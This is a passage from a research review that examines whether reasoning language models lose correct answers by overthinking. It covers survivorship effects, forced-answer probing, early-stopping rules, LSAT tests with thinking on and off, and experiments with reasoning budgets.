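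One of the early mistakes they list is "overanalyzing the problem's assumptions", which resembles considering too many interpretations. This gives the hypothesis some support, since it suggests that attention to odd readings can lead a model's reasoning astray early on. But a model that goes wrong in the first fifth of its response may never have found the right answer before making the mistake.

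Token limits also add to the correlation between longer responses and wrong answers. Su and colleagues stopped every response at about 8,000 tokens. The wrong responses on MATH averaged more than 6,000, so many of them probably reached the limit before the model chose any answer. The researchers mention this as one possible reason the longest responses fail.

### Traces that finish early

Some studies plot accuracy against the amount of reasoning a model has done so far. They interrupt each reasoning trace at regular points, force the model to answer immediately, and average the accuracy of these forced answers over all the traces still running. The curve can fall even when no answer changes, because traces on easy questions finish early and leave the average. This effect, called survivorship, means that a falling curve doesn't necessarily show that models lose correct answers as they continue.

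Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) give an example with four traces in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. At the earlier point, three of the four forced answers are correct, so accuracy is 75%. Two of the correct traces then finish, leaving one correct trace and one wrong trace still running, so accuracy at the later point is 50%. Accuracy has fallen by 25 points although no trace has changed its answer.

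The researchers split any such change into two parts. Call the earlier point T and the later one T′. M(T) is the accuracy of the forced answers at T among all traces still running at T, and M(T′) is the same for T′. S(T) is the accuracy at T of only those traces that will still be running at T′. Then:

M(T′) − M(T) = [M(T′) − S(T)] + [S(T) − M(T)]

The first bracket compares the same traces at two points, so it measures the effect of further reasoning on their answers. The second compares two groups of traces at one point, so it measures only the effect of some traces finishing. In the example, M(T) is 75% and S(T) and M(T′) are both 50%, so the first bracket is 0 and the second is −25 points.

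Zhou and colleagues applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, forcing an answer every 512 tokens on 367 of the harder problems in MATH-500. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points, even though the traces that continued became more accurate. Their improvement added 8.5 points (95% interval 2.1 to 14.5), but the removal of traces that finished subtracted 16.8. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, with a gain of 20.0 from the continuing traces and a loss of 24.4 from traces finishing.

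The researchers repeated the calculation for other models, a second set of problems and different settings, 11 combinations in all. The change within traces was positive and the change from traces finishing was negative in every combination. The result was least certain in the only combination with a limit of 16,384 tokens, where the estimated gain within traces was 7.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8. All the problems were mathematical and the largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to logic questions or to recent large models. The equation holds for any model and any kind of question.

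A gain within traces is the share of answers that changed from wrong to right minus the share that changed from right to wrong, so it can be positive even when some traces lost a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues measured these losses separately by having a model continue several times from points where it had a correct answer, and found that they were rare.

Survivorship explains falling curves of this kind, but not the results of studies that sort finished responses by total length, as Su and colleagues did. The token limit matters more in those studies. When Zhou and colleagues sorted their traces by total length, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens. The limit had stopped 41% of the traces, and excluding them reduced the fall to 2.4 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, excluding the unfinished traces reduced the fall from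 8.6 points to 1.1, which is compatible with no fall. This also excludes many of the hardest problems, so some of the reduction reflects problem difficulty.

### Logic problems of similar difficulty

*HyperLogic*, the set of 195 logic problems in Chinese described earlier, allows a comparison with much newer models. The researchers ranked the problems by the seven models' average error rate and divided them into three groups of 65. The table gives the median number of reasoning tokens, in thousands, for the easiest and hardest groups.

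| Model | Easiest third, right | Easiest third, wrong | Hardest third, right | Hardest third, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.4 | 12.9 | 31.9 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 73.4 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5 | 22.9 | 43.0 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 11.3 | 15.5 | 33.2 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.3 | 34.3 | 61.6 | 41.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32.3 | 47.4 | 63.7 | 67.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 6.5 | 20.4 | 11.9 | 26.4 |

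On the easiest problems, six of the seven models reasoned for longer when they were wrong. In both the middle and hardest groups, the same five models reasoned for longer when they were right. Whether reasoning is longer for right or wrong answers therefore depends on both the model and the difficulty of the problem.

The results for the easiest third match the hypothesis's prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. The problems were grouped by their average difficulty for seven models, so a problem in the easiest third can still be hard for one model, which may then write more and fail. In the hardest third, the correct traces were longer than the wrong ones for most models. Remaining differences in difficulty less easily explain this result, because they should make the wrong traces longer.

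The clearest case is Claude Opus 5, whose median reasoning trace on the hardest problems was nearly eight times as long when it was right as when it was wrong. It may have mistaken some of these problems for simpler ones and stopped too soon, which would fit the fact that missed cases were its most common type of error.

Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro fits the hypothesis best. In every group, its median trace was two to three times as long when it was wrong as when it was right. But missed cases were its most common error too, and its long wrong traces could equally come from losing track of the cases. GLM-5.3 also wrote more when it was wrong, but in 99 of its 585 runs it reached its limit of 131,000 tokens without giving a readable answer. The researchers counted those runs as wrong, which probably explains part of the difference.

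The pattern is no clearer across models. The two most accurate, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had overall medians of 22,300 and 16,100 tokens. GLM-5.3 had by far the highest median, at 52,700, and the second-lowest accuracy. Doubao had the lowest median and the lowest accuracy.

### Length and the number of interpretations

Even proof that longer reasoning causes errors would not show that considering too many interpretations causes them, because the extra text often contains something else. On *HyperLogic*, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 wrote an estimated 6,400 and 6,800 tokens after their first complete draft of the answers, about nine times as much as Kimi K3. In much of this text, they checked their work and wrote out the answers again.

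Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured exploration and repetition separately in *ReEfBench*. They generated logic problems in which a model works from statements like "Rex is a dog" and "All dogs are vertebrates" to a conclusion up to 11 steps away. A second model split each response into individual claims, and a program checked whether each claim followed from the premises. The exploration score reflects how many different valid claims the response contained, and the redundancy score reflects how often it repeated sentences and claims. Both run from 0 to 1. The table shows results for some of the 25 models on the hardest problems, including the average depth of valid reasoning each reached.

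| Model | Tokens | Exploration | Redundancy | Depth reached (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 16,800 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 10.5 |
| 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1 | 6,000 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,700 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning on | 3,500 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 3,400 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-reasoning version | 3,400 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 10.0 |

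The last four models wrote responses of almost the same length, but their exploration scores range from 0.09 to 0.83. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than any of those four but explored almost nothing. Someone who used length to measure exploration would have ranked these models wrongly.

The models that explored little also reached the least depth, but this does not show that exploration helps. The score counts only valid claims, so a model that reasons badly scores low however many possibilities it tries. The score also does not count interpretations. The researchers removed an obvious second reading by telling the models that "A is B" means that A belongs to category B, not that the two are identical.

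The structure of a trace also predicts errors better than its length. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to turn each trace into a tree, in which a new approach or a return to an earlier step starts a new branch. They then trained a neural network to predict from the tree whether the answer was right. On MMLU-Pro, its predictions were correct for 71% to 76% of responses, compared with 55% to 64% for predictions based on length alone. The network associated too much branching, among other patterns, with wrong answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* similarly found that the share of a trace spent on abandoned attempts predicted errors more strongly than length. Both measures are closer to the hypothesis than token counts are, but a model can start a new branch or abandon an attempt without considering a new interpretation.

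*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer still to the hypothesis. It uses multiple-choice questions that test for social stereotypes, where the options are two people from different social groups and "unknown". A language model marked a reasoning trace as overthinking if it showed excessive doubt or returned to the same options more than three times. In the paper's example, which shows the kind of drift the hypothesis describes, the reasoning model chooses one option because the passage does not mention drug use, then considers another in case the question assumes that poverty leads to drug use.

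Traces from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B that were marked as overthinking averaged 885 tokens, while the rest averaged 378. Because the label was partly a measure of length, Ramineni and colleagues controlled for length in their statistical model. Marked traces still had about 2.5 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer that matched the stereotype. This association was much stronger when the model was prompted to beware of bias and use only the passage. Length also had a separate effect.

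Of the correlations, this is the best evidence that going back and forth between options is itself a bad sign. But it covers few of the models' errors, because only 0.72% of all answers were both wrong and stereotyped, while nearly 10% were wrong. The analysis controlled for question type but not for the difficulty of each question, so a question on which the model is uncertain could cause both the wavering and the wrong answer. The finding may not extend to other model families. GPT-OSS-120B showed no such overthinking, although its traces on these questions averaged fewer than 100 tokens.

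## Stopping a model partway through its reasoning

Researchers test whether a model had the correct answer before it gave a wrong one by stopping it partway through its reasoning and making it reply. If it answers correctly when stopped but wrongly when left to continue, it had the correct answer available and lost it. The main experiments of this kind used mathematics, science, programming and image questions, not logic questions like those in the LSAT.

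### Forcing an answer

Researchers first let the model answer a question normally and save its full reasoning trace. They then cut the trace at intervals. For each cut, they give the model the question and the trace up to that point, followed by an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete the answer. They mark each of these forced answers right or wrong to see where the model gained the correct answer and where it lost it.

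On the invented item about job applicants, a model might answer A at the first two cuts, then B at the third cut and at the end. The researcher would then know to look for a new interpretation between the second and third cuts.

Studies cut the reasoning at different intervals. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, adapted the method from Lanham and colleagues (2023) and forced an answer after every sentence. *Thinking Past the Answer* cut at every line break and added the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." Zhou and colleagues cut every 512 tokens.

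A forced answer is artificial, since the model did not stop there on its own. To see how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues ended the reasoning at 160 cuts without starting the answer for the model. In 69% of cases the model gave no answer and tended to resume reasoning instead. When it did answer, its answer and the forced one were both right or both wrong 86% of the time.

### Verbose and harmful overthinking

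*Thinking Past the Answer* defines two kinds of overthinking in terms of forced answers. Suppose a trace has N steps. Let z(i) be 1 if the answer forced after step i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so that z(0) describes the answer with no reasoning and z(N) the final answer. Let τ be the first step at which z is 1. If the model continues past τ, then:

Verbose overthinking: z(τ) = 1 and z(N) = 1

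Harmful overthinking: z(τ) = 1 and z(N) = 0

If a model loses the correct answer but finds it again before the end, its overthinking is only verbose. Neither term applies if no forced answer is ever correct.

Someone with the answer key could stop every trace at τ. This would turn each case of harmful overthinking into a correct answer and change no other result. Accuracy with this ideal stopping therefore equals ordinary accuracy plus the rate of harmful overthinking, so a large gain from ideal stopping and a high rate of harmful overthinking are the same finding, even if a study reports both.

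### Commitment and verdict

Each z records a single answer, and the model might give a different one if asked again at the same point. Zhou and colleagues use probabilities instead. The commitment at a given point is the probability that an answer forced there is correct. The verdict at that point is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. A researcher can estimate the commitment by forcing several answers at the same point, and the verdict by letting the model continue from there several times.

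Stopping at that point gives an accuracy equal to the commitment, and continuing gives an accuracy equal to the verdict. So the gain from stopping is:

gain = commitment − verdict

Stopping helps only when the commitment is higher than the verdict. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two traces both have a verdict of 50%, but one has a commitment of 75% and the other 25%. Stopping gains 25 percentage points on the first trace and loses 25 on the second. A tool that predicts only whether the final answer will be right cannot tell these traces apart.

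The gap between the two numbers also equals the expected loss from further reasoning. At the end of a trace, the current answer is the final answer, so commitment and verdict are equal. If the commitment is now 75% and the verdict 50%, later reasoning must lower the commitment by 25 points on average. An accurate verdict doesn't drift predictably in this way, just as a forecaster who knew that today's 50% would fall to 40% should already forecast 40%. A steady verdict is therefore not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

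Harmful overthinking can occur even where stopping would be a mistake. Suppose the forced answer at some point is right in 30% of runs and the final answer in 60%, so stopping there would lower accuracy by 30 percentage points. If the two answers are independent, the forced answer will be right and the final one wrong in 12% of runs (0.3 × 0.4). All of those runs meet the definition of harmful overthinking.

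### Two very different estimates

*Thinking Past the Answer* (June 2026) found that models lost a lot of accuracy by reasoning past a correct answer. Its main tests covered five visual reasoning models and six sets of image questions. According to the abstract, stopping at the first correct forced answer raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average and by up to 21%. The body of the paper reports a larger gain of 23.3 points for one model on mathematics problems with diagrams. Among questions that a model got right at some point, harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form questions.

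The chance that a model's forced answer was still correct fell to about 20% roughly 100 steps after its first correct forced answer. Survivorship may explain part of the drop.

The researchers also had another model classify 4,842 harmful traces by the kind of error that displaced the correct answer. Visual and logical errors dominated, and arithmetic was never the largest category. In one trace, the model reached the right count of six, then decided that two bricks were missing on the right-hand side and answered five. This is close to a new interpretation, but of the picture rather than the question's wording. No category covered new interpretations of the wording, so any such cases were probably classified as logical errors, along with contradictions and irrelevant detours.

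A smaller test used text only. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are numbers.

| Model and questions | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy if stopped at first correct answer | Harmful overthinking | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% | 126 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% | 177 |
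| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% | 373 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% | 514 |

Taken at face value, half of Qwen3's wrong answers on GPQA came after it had found the right one.

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues found much smaller losses on competition mathematics. They took every trace in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave a correct forced answer within its first 2,048 tokens, and marked the first point where it did so. This gave 379 points, chosen without looking at how the traces ended. They had the model continue four times from each point, and it lost the correct answer in 3.6% of the continuations (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). It never lost the answer at 348 of the points, and lost it all four times at only three.

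The losses were concentrated in a few places. From 12 of the 379 points, the original traces had gone on to a wrong answer. New continuations from those 12 points kept the correct answer 48% of the time, compared with 98% from the other points, so continuing was riskier there but still about as likely to end right as wrong. In a separate test with eight new traces for each of 367 problems, ten problems produced 40% of the losses.

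In that separate test, about 700 of the 2,936 traces ended wrong, and about one in seven of those (100) had contained a correct forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens. Another 249 traces had no correct forced answer in that stretch but ended right, so traces that gained a correct answer later outnumbered those that lost one by about 2.5 to 1.

### Planting a wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the model abandon correct answers. At 90 of the 379 points, they added a sentence to the reasoning in which the model appeared to notice an error and name a wrong answer as the correct one. When they forced the model to answer immediately afterwards, it was correct only 32.2% of the time and gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the added sentence, and with the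 planted answer only 5% of the time.

The model's commitment had dropped sharply, but its verdict had hardly changed. Stopping the model at that point would have preserved an error it was about to correct. This counts against a simple version of the over-exploration hypothesis, in which a rival answer replaces the right one just by coming up.

Tests that plant a wrong number in a model's reasoning are weaker evidence about rival interpretations. The model can usually catch the number by redoing the calculation. But if it has started to read "some" as "some but not all", redoing the deduction under that reading will confirm the wrong answer.

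### Correct answers by luck

Zhou and colleagues also calculated the gain from perfect stopping, using the answer key to stop each trace at a correct forced answer whenever it had one. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. These estimates are rough because each gain comes from two traces, out of 110 and 80 respectively. Still, *Thinking Past the Answer* made essentially the same calculation on text questions and found gains of 20 to 33 points.

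One reason for the disagreement is that a search for the first correct answer also finds lucky ones. Consider a model that guesses at random on a question with five options. If researchers force five answers from it, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so at least one is right 67% of the time. Its final answer, another independent guess, is wrong 80% of the time. The share of runs that would count as harmful overthinking is:

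(1 − 0.8^5) × 0.8 ≈ 54%

This model's commitment and verdict are both 20% accurate at every point, and it never had a correct answer to lose. Yet stopping at the first correct answer would seem to raise its accuracy from 20% to 74%. As the reasoning is cut at more points, the rate of falsely detected harmful overthinking approaches 80%.

Qwen3 had over 100 chances per trace to give a correct forced answer on GPQA, yet half of its wrong answers had no correct forced answer before them, so it must often have been consistently wrong instead of guessing afresh at every cut. But Datta and colleagues found about three brief flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, in which the forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. About half of the multiple-choice questions showed no lasting change of answer. If a brief flip lands on the right option, the question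 counts as solved under the first-correct rule.

Most answers forced right after the insertion repeated the planted answer, which suggests how such flips arise. If a model is going through the options of a multiple-choice question one by one, it may answer with whichever option it has just considered when interrupted, including the intended one.

Zhou and colleagues found signs of such brief correct answers in their own data. When they required the same correct answer at two consecutive cuts, the number of harmful traces fell from ten to eight for the smaller model and from nine to three for the larger. In a set of 240 traces, they found five harmful ones with cuts every 1,024 or 512 tokens, but seven with cuts every 256. The two extra traces had held a correct answer only briefly, between the wider cuts.

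Their 379 points may include some lucky answers, because they too used the answer key to find the first correct one. But each trace had at most four cuts in its first 2,048 tokens, and a random guess is very unlikely to solve a competition problem that isn't multiple choice. *Thinking Past the Answer* forced an answer at every line break, which meant hundreds of attempts per trace on AIME.

*ThinkBrake* (2025) has the same weakness. It forced an answer at every sentence boundary and found that perfect stopping would recover 61% of failures on AIME problems. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) instead sampled answers repeatedly at each step and stopped the reasoning once a score based on those answers levelled off. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 48.4%, and the rate at which right answers turned wrong fell from 5.4% to zero. The accuracy gain is close to Zhou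 and colleagues' estimate, although these models failed more than half the time.

Luck may not explain the whole disagreement. *Thinking Past the Answer* repeated one of its image tests with different random seeds and found that the first correct answer tended to come early or late on the same questions each time. Independent guesses would not produce this consistency, although the many questions the model could answer without any reasoning would account for some of it.

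Difficulty may matter too. GPQA and AIME are harder than most of the problems Zhou and colleagues used, and models may be more likely to abandon a correct answer on hard questions. When Zhou and colleagues tried AIME problems, only 12 of 120 traces reached a correct answer early. None of those 12 lost it, but with so few traces, the true rate of loss could be as high as 25%.

### Multiple-choice and free-form questions

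*Thinking Past the Answer* concludes that the early correct answers were not luck. If the model were changing its answers at random, apparent harm should be at least as high on multiple-choice questions as on free-form ones, because a random answer is far more likely to be correct when there are only a few options. The study instead found 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on free-form ones.

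The two formats were tested on different questions, which weakens the comparison. The questions differed in difficulty, and the largest gains from ideal stopping were on the hardest sets. Trace length also differed, at least in the text-only test. Traces on free-form AIME were about three times as long as those on multiple-choice GPQA, so they received about three times as many forced answers, each another chance to be right once. Lucky hits are also possible on free-form questions. A model that wavers between two candidate numbers, one of them correct, will hit the right one as easily as a model that wavers between two options.

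A larger study provides a better test of the reply. In October 2026, Guan, Li and colleagues introduced "step-wise truncation probing" in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They collected 16 traces per question from each of six models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and cut each trace roughly every 256 tokens. At each cut they sampled 16 answers instead of one, which gives an estimate of the commitment. They then compared the highest accuracy at any cut with the accuracy at the end of the trace.

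The 963 questions covered mathematics, science and programming, but not logic. The table shows averages over the six models. Answers are free-form in MATH-500 and AIME, multiple-choice in GPQA, and computer programs in LiveCodeBench.

| Questions | Accuracy with full reasoning | Reasoning tokens | Drop from best cut to end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.6% | 3,678 | 1.8 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 67.2% | 13,121 | 4.9 |
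| GPQA | 63.2% | 5,668 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1% | 10,659 | 12.4 |

Here, all six models showed a larger drop on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, than on either mathematics set. AIME and GPQA make the most useful comparison because the models were about equally accurate on them. The AIME traces were more than twice as long, so they offered more cuts at which a lucky answer could appear, yet the drop on GPQA was over three times as large. Luck would produce this pattern, and the pattern contradicts the reply.

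Comparing GPQA with AIME doesn't settle the matter, because the two also differ in subject. A cleaner test would pose the same questions with and without their answer options. The programming result is also hard to explain by luck alone, since a model is unlikely to write a working program by chance.

### How much of the drop is noise

Sampling 16 answers per cut reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model has a steady 50% chance of answering correctly throughout a trace with 22 cuts, about the average number on GPQA. Some cuts will score above 50% by chance, and on average the best one will score about 73%. The trace will then seem to lose about 23 points by the end, although the model's chance of answering correctly never changed. This effect is largest when the model is unsure and disappears when it is always right, which may partly explain why the drop was so small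 on MATH-500.

Guan and colleagues checked how their average drop depended on the number of answers per cut. It was 11.1 points with four answers, 9.9 with eight, 9.3 with twelve and 9.0 with sixteen. The drop was still shrinking when they ran out of samples, so the true drop is probably smaller than 9 points.

Another of their results supports the same conclusion. If someone with the answer key stopped every trace at its best cut, average accuracy would rise from 72% to about 81%. If that person had to choose one token limit per question and apply it to all 16 traces, accuracy would reach only about 76%. The shared limit is chosen using 256 answers, so luck can affect the choice much less. Some of the difference may not be due to luck, because traces on the same question can go wrong at different points and a shared limit cannot adapt to that.

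The study also found that more surplus reasoning did not mean a larger loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, 79% of the reasoning came after the best stopping point, the highest share of any set, but the drop in accuracy was the smallest. Most late steps left accuracy unchanged. Among those that changed it, losses became more common relative to gains, and in some late stretches losses outnumbered gains.

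### Stopping without the answer key

In practice, a system has to decide when to stop without knowing the right answer. A simple rule is to stop once successive forced answers agree. Zhou and colleagues found that this rule lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5% for their smaller model and from 77.5% to 61.3% for the larger. It should have raised accuracy if models usually found the right answer early and then abandoned it. None of the other practical rules they tried improved accuracy while saving tokens.

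*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on GPQA, whose multiple-choice format is closer to a logic exam's. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 34.3% for a 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1, from 48.0% to 20.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and from 72.7% to 35.9% for Qwen3-30B. Models can evidently settle on a wrong answer for a while and then correct it, so a rule based only on agreement stops them too soon.

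The rule lowers accuracy less when it requires more unchanged answers. In the image tests of *Thinking Past the Answer*, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% with stopping after two unchanged answers, and to 64.3% with stopping after five. The study also reports that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-answer rule. This increase is hard to reconcile with the study's definition of harmful overthinking, under which accuracy plus harmful overthinking should equal the share of traces with a correct forced answer. Cutting traces short cannot increase that share, yet the sum rises from 76.6% to 82.7%.

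Min and colleagues designed a more cautious rule, which stops the model only after its steps start to repeat earlier ones and the forced answer is then stable and confident. On GPQA, accuracy stayed at 49.0% for the R1 imitation and rose from 48.0% to 48.5% for Nemotron and from 72.7% to 75.8% for Qwen3-30B, the last a gain of about six of the 198 questions. Over five models and five sets of mathematics and science questions, the rule reduced token use by 26% with little change in accuracy. Because it depends on repetition, it would probably not stop a model that had just taken up a new interpretation, which is when over-exploration would be harmful.

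## Turning reasoning off or changing its amount

If considering too many interpretations makes models fail, they should sometimes do better when they reason less. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same questions with reasoning on and off, or by asking it to reason more or less. Some of these tests used real multiple-choice logic questions, unlike the main interruption experiments.

### The LSAT with thinking on and off

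Ku ran the most direct test, giving the same LSAT questions to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 with their separate thinking phase on and off. Of the eight models in the study, only these two, both from 2025, could be run both ways. The table shows the results for 633 logical reasoning questions from ten older tests, with some counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
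| Wrong with thinking off | 30 | 38 |
| Wrong with thinking on | 6 | 13 |
| Right only with thinking on | 26 | 28 |
| Right only with thinking off | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong both ways | 4 | 10 |

Thinking fixed most of the errors and introduced very few. GPT-5 missed six questions with thinking on, only two of which it had answered correctly with thinking off. Claude missed 13, including three it had answered correctly with thinking off. So at most five of the two models' 19 remaining errors (26%) were on questions they could answer without thinking, close to the 28% that Zhao and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B on science questions.

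Even those five errors may have nothing to do with over-exploration. If GPT-5 had guessed at random among the five options on the six questions it missed with thinking on, it would have got 1.2 right on average. Claude would have got 2.6 of its 13. With thinking off, they actually got two and three right, only slightly more.

But the comparison could miss some cases of over-exploration. A model might fail a question with thinking off, then, with thinking on, find the right answer partway through and abandon it. Its answer would be counted as wrong in both conditions. Finding such cases would require forcing the model to answer partway through its thinking, which Ku did not do.

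### How much the answers vary between runs

Ku's comparison used one run in each mode, so variation between runs could account for some of the differences. GPT-5 missed six logical reasoning questions with thinking on in that comparison, but 16 in the first run of Ku's repeated-sampling test, which also had thinking on. The majority vote corrected 11 of those 16 and made no right answers wrong. Claude missed 17 in the first run, and the vote corrected eight but made two right answers wrong.

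If Ku had compared thinking off with that run of GPT-5, the model would probably have appeared to miss more questions because of thinking. But the 16 errors in that run are unusual. GPT-5 made between six and nine in the study's other runs on these questions with thinking on, so the settings may have differed.

Another test suggests that GPT-5's six errors were stable. When Ku shuffled the answer options, GPT-5 missed the same six logical reasoning questions and two more. This makes random slips a less likely explanation, but it is still consistent with reasoning that repeatedly leads to the same wrong option. Claude's errors were less stable, since shuffling corrected two and added three.

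Thinking made almost no difference to Claude's score on the 404 reading comprehension questions, which depend more on what a passage means. With thinking on, Claude got five questions right that it had otherwise missed, and missed four that it had otherwise got right. Shuffling the options changed the outcome on six of these questions, so the gains and losses from thinking could easily be noise.

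### What the switch changes

A model with its thinking phase turned off can still reason in its visible reply if the prompt allows it. Ku's plainest prompt just asks for the answer, yet Claude replied to one question with that prompt by going through all five options, even though it had already done so in its thinking. Ku does not say which prompt the models received with thinking off, but the thinking-on scores in the comparison match those for the plainest prompt, so the "off" condition probably included some written reasoning.

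Smaller models clearly still reason in their answers when thinking is turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with thinking on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted 196 words that signal reflection in the same model's direct answers to GPQA questions, and none in the answers of an older model with no thinking mode.

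Ku's test may compare a lot of reasoning with a little, and may understate how much reasoning helps. It also changes the whole thinking phase at once. A model that thinks can consider more readings, but it can also check its deductions and compare the options more carefully. The benefits of checking could hide some harm from extra readings.

The models may also have seen the questions before, because the ten older tests predate their training cutoffs. A model that has memorized an answer will give it with thinking on or off. Ku therefore repeated the comparison on a test from April 2025, after the cutoffs. On its 50 logical reasoning questions, thinking corrected three of GPT-5's answers and five of Claude's, and made no right answers wrong. Each model still missed one question with thinking on. But a test this small can't rule out that thinking turns up to about 6% of answers from right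 to wrong.

### Asking for a more thorough method

Ku also varied the prompt, which comes a little closer to varying how much a model considers. One prompt told the model to act as an expert LSAT instructor, identify the gap in the argument, and give a specific reason for eliminating each wrong option. Another told it to reply with only a letter. The table shows accuracy on the 633 logical reasoning questions with thinking on.

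| Model | Plain question | Detailed method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.8% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.8% | 95.9% | 97.3% |

Gemini got about 10 more questions wrong with the detailed method than with the plain question, and Kimi about 12 more. This slightly supports the hypothesis, because that method made the models examine every option. But the other three models hardly changed, and in a study of eight models, one or two are likely to show such a difference by chance. Ku concludes that the choice of prompt has no meaningful effect.

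Examining the options more carefully seems to help small models. Ku trained a 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1 to score the quality of the reasoning in its own traces, then had it pick the best of five answers to each question. Its accuracy on the 50 newer logic questions rose from 52% to 62%, while a majority vote gave 50%. Ku inspected nine questions from the whole test that the model got right with scoring and wrong with the vote. In each case, the model had picked one of the few answers in which it examined each option more carefully.

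Traces from small models can look like over-exploration when they are not. In one question from the newer test, a researcher argues that Massachusetts was not the first government outside China to issue paper currency, because New France had paid soldiers in playing cards in 1685. The solver has to find the missing assumption, which is that the cards were made of paper.

All six larger models answered correctly. An 8-billion-parameter imitation of R1 wrote more than 26,000 characters, switched many times between two wrong options, wrote that it was "overcomplicating this", and chose one of them. It never seems to have had the correct answer, which it dismissed near the start because the passage does not say what the cards were made of. The argument needs the assumption because that fact is missing.

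### Reasoning budgets and deduction puzzles

Switching reasoning off doesn't show how a reasoning model performs when it is made to reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

One of their tasks was a set of 200 "zebra puzzles", from five by five to eight by eight in size, which are logic grids like those in ZebraLogic. All but the largest puzzles contained irrelevant clues.

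In the "controlled" set-up, the researchers varied the amount of reasoning by imposing a budget. For Claude and the open models, the prompt contained a phrase such as "don't think", "think harder" or "ultrathink" and a number of tokens to use. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. Larger budgets led to longer reasoning, but the relationship was modest.

In the "natural" set-up, the prompt did not mention a budget. The researchers ranked five answers to each puzzle by length, much as Su and colleagues had done in mathematics.

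Accuracy on the puzzles fell more consistently with longer reasoning when the length varied naturally than when the researchers set a budget. Without a set budget, all three models that the researchers discuss in detail did worse in their longer answers, and R1 did worst. As the set budget increased, R1's accuracy also fell, while Claude Opus 4's rose, fell and then recovered. The changes for o3 were mostly within the margin of error, except on the largest puzzles, where it improved with more reasoning.

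Gema and colleagues suggest that models left to choose their own length are more prone to overthinking, and that explicit budgets may discourage undirected exploration. A simpler explanation is that when models choose their own length, the long answers may be the ones with an early mistake, as *Re²* found. Only the imposed budgets vary length experimentally, and the weaker, less regular results under them fit this explanation.

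The researchers also read the shortest and longest traces from the natural set-up. In the short ones, the model worked through the clues systematically. In the long ones, it often engaged in what the researchers call "unfocused exploration", trying every possible configuration and second-guessing its deductions. This closely resembles the hypothesis, but it does not show whether the model had found the right answer before it started second-guessing. The possibilities it tried were also arrangements, as in ZebraLogic, rather than interpretations of the clues.

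More reasoning clearly helped o3 only on the largest puzzles, whose eight-by-eight grids allow far more arrangements than five-by-five ones. This does not fit the idea that too many possibilities are the problem. The largest puzzles were also the only ones without irrelevant clues, so distraction may matter more than the number of possibilities.

A much simpler task from the same study gives the hypothesis better support. The model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probability, and has to say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When the researchers raised its reasoning budget, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. In the traces they read, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant material.

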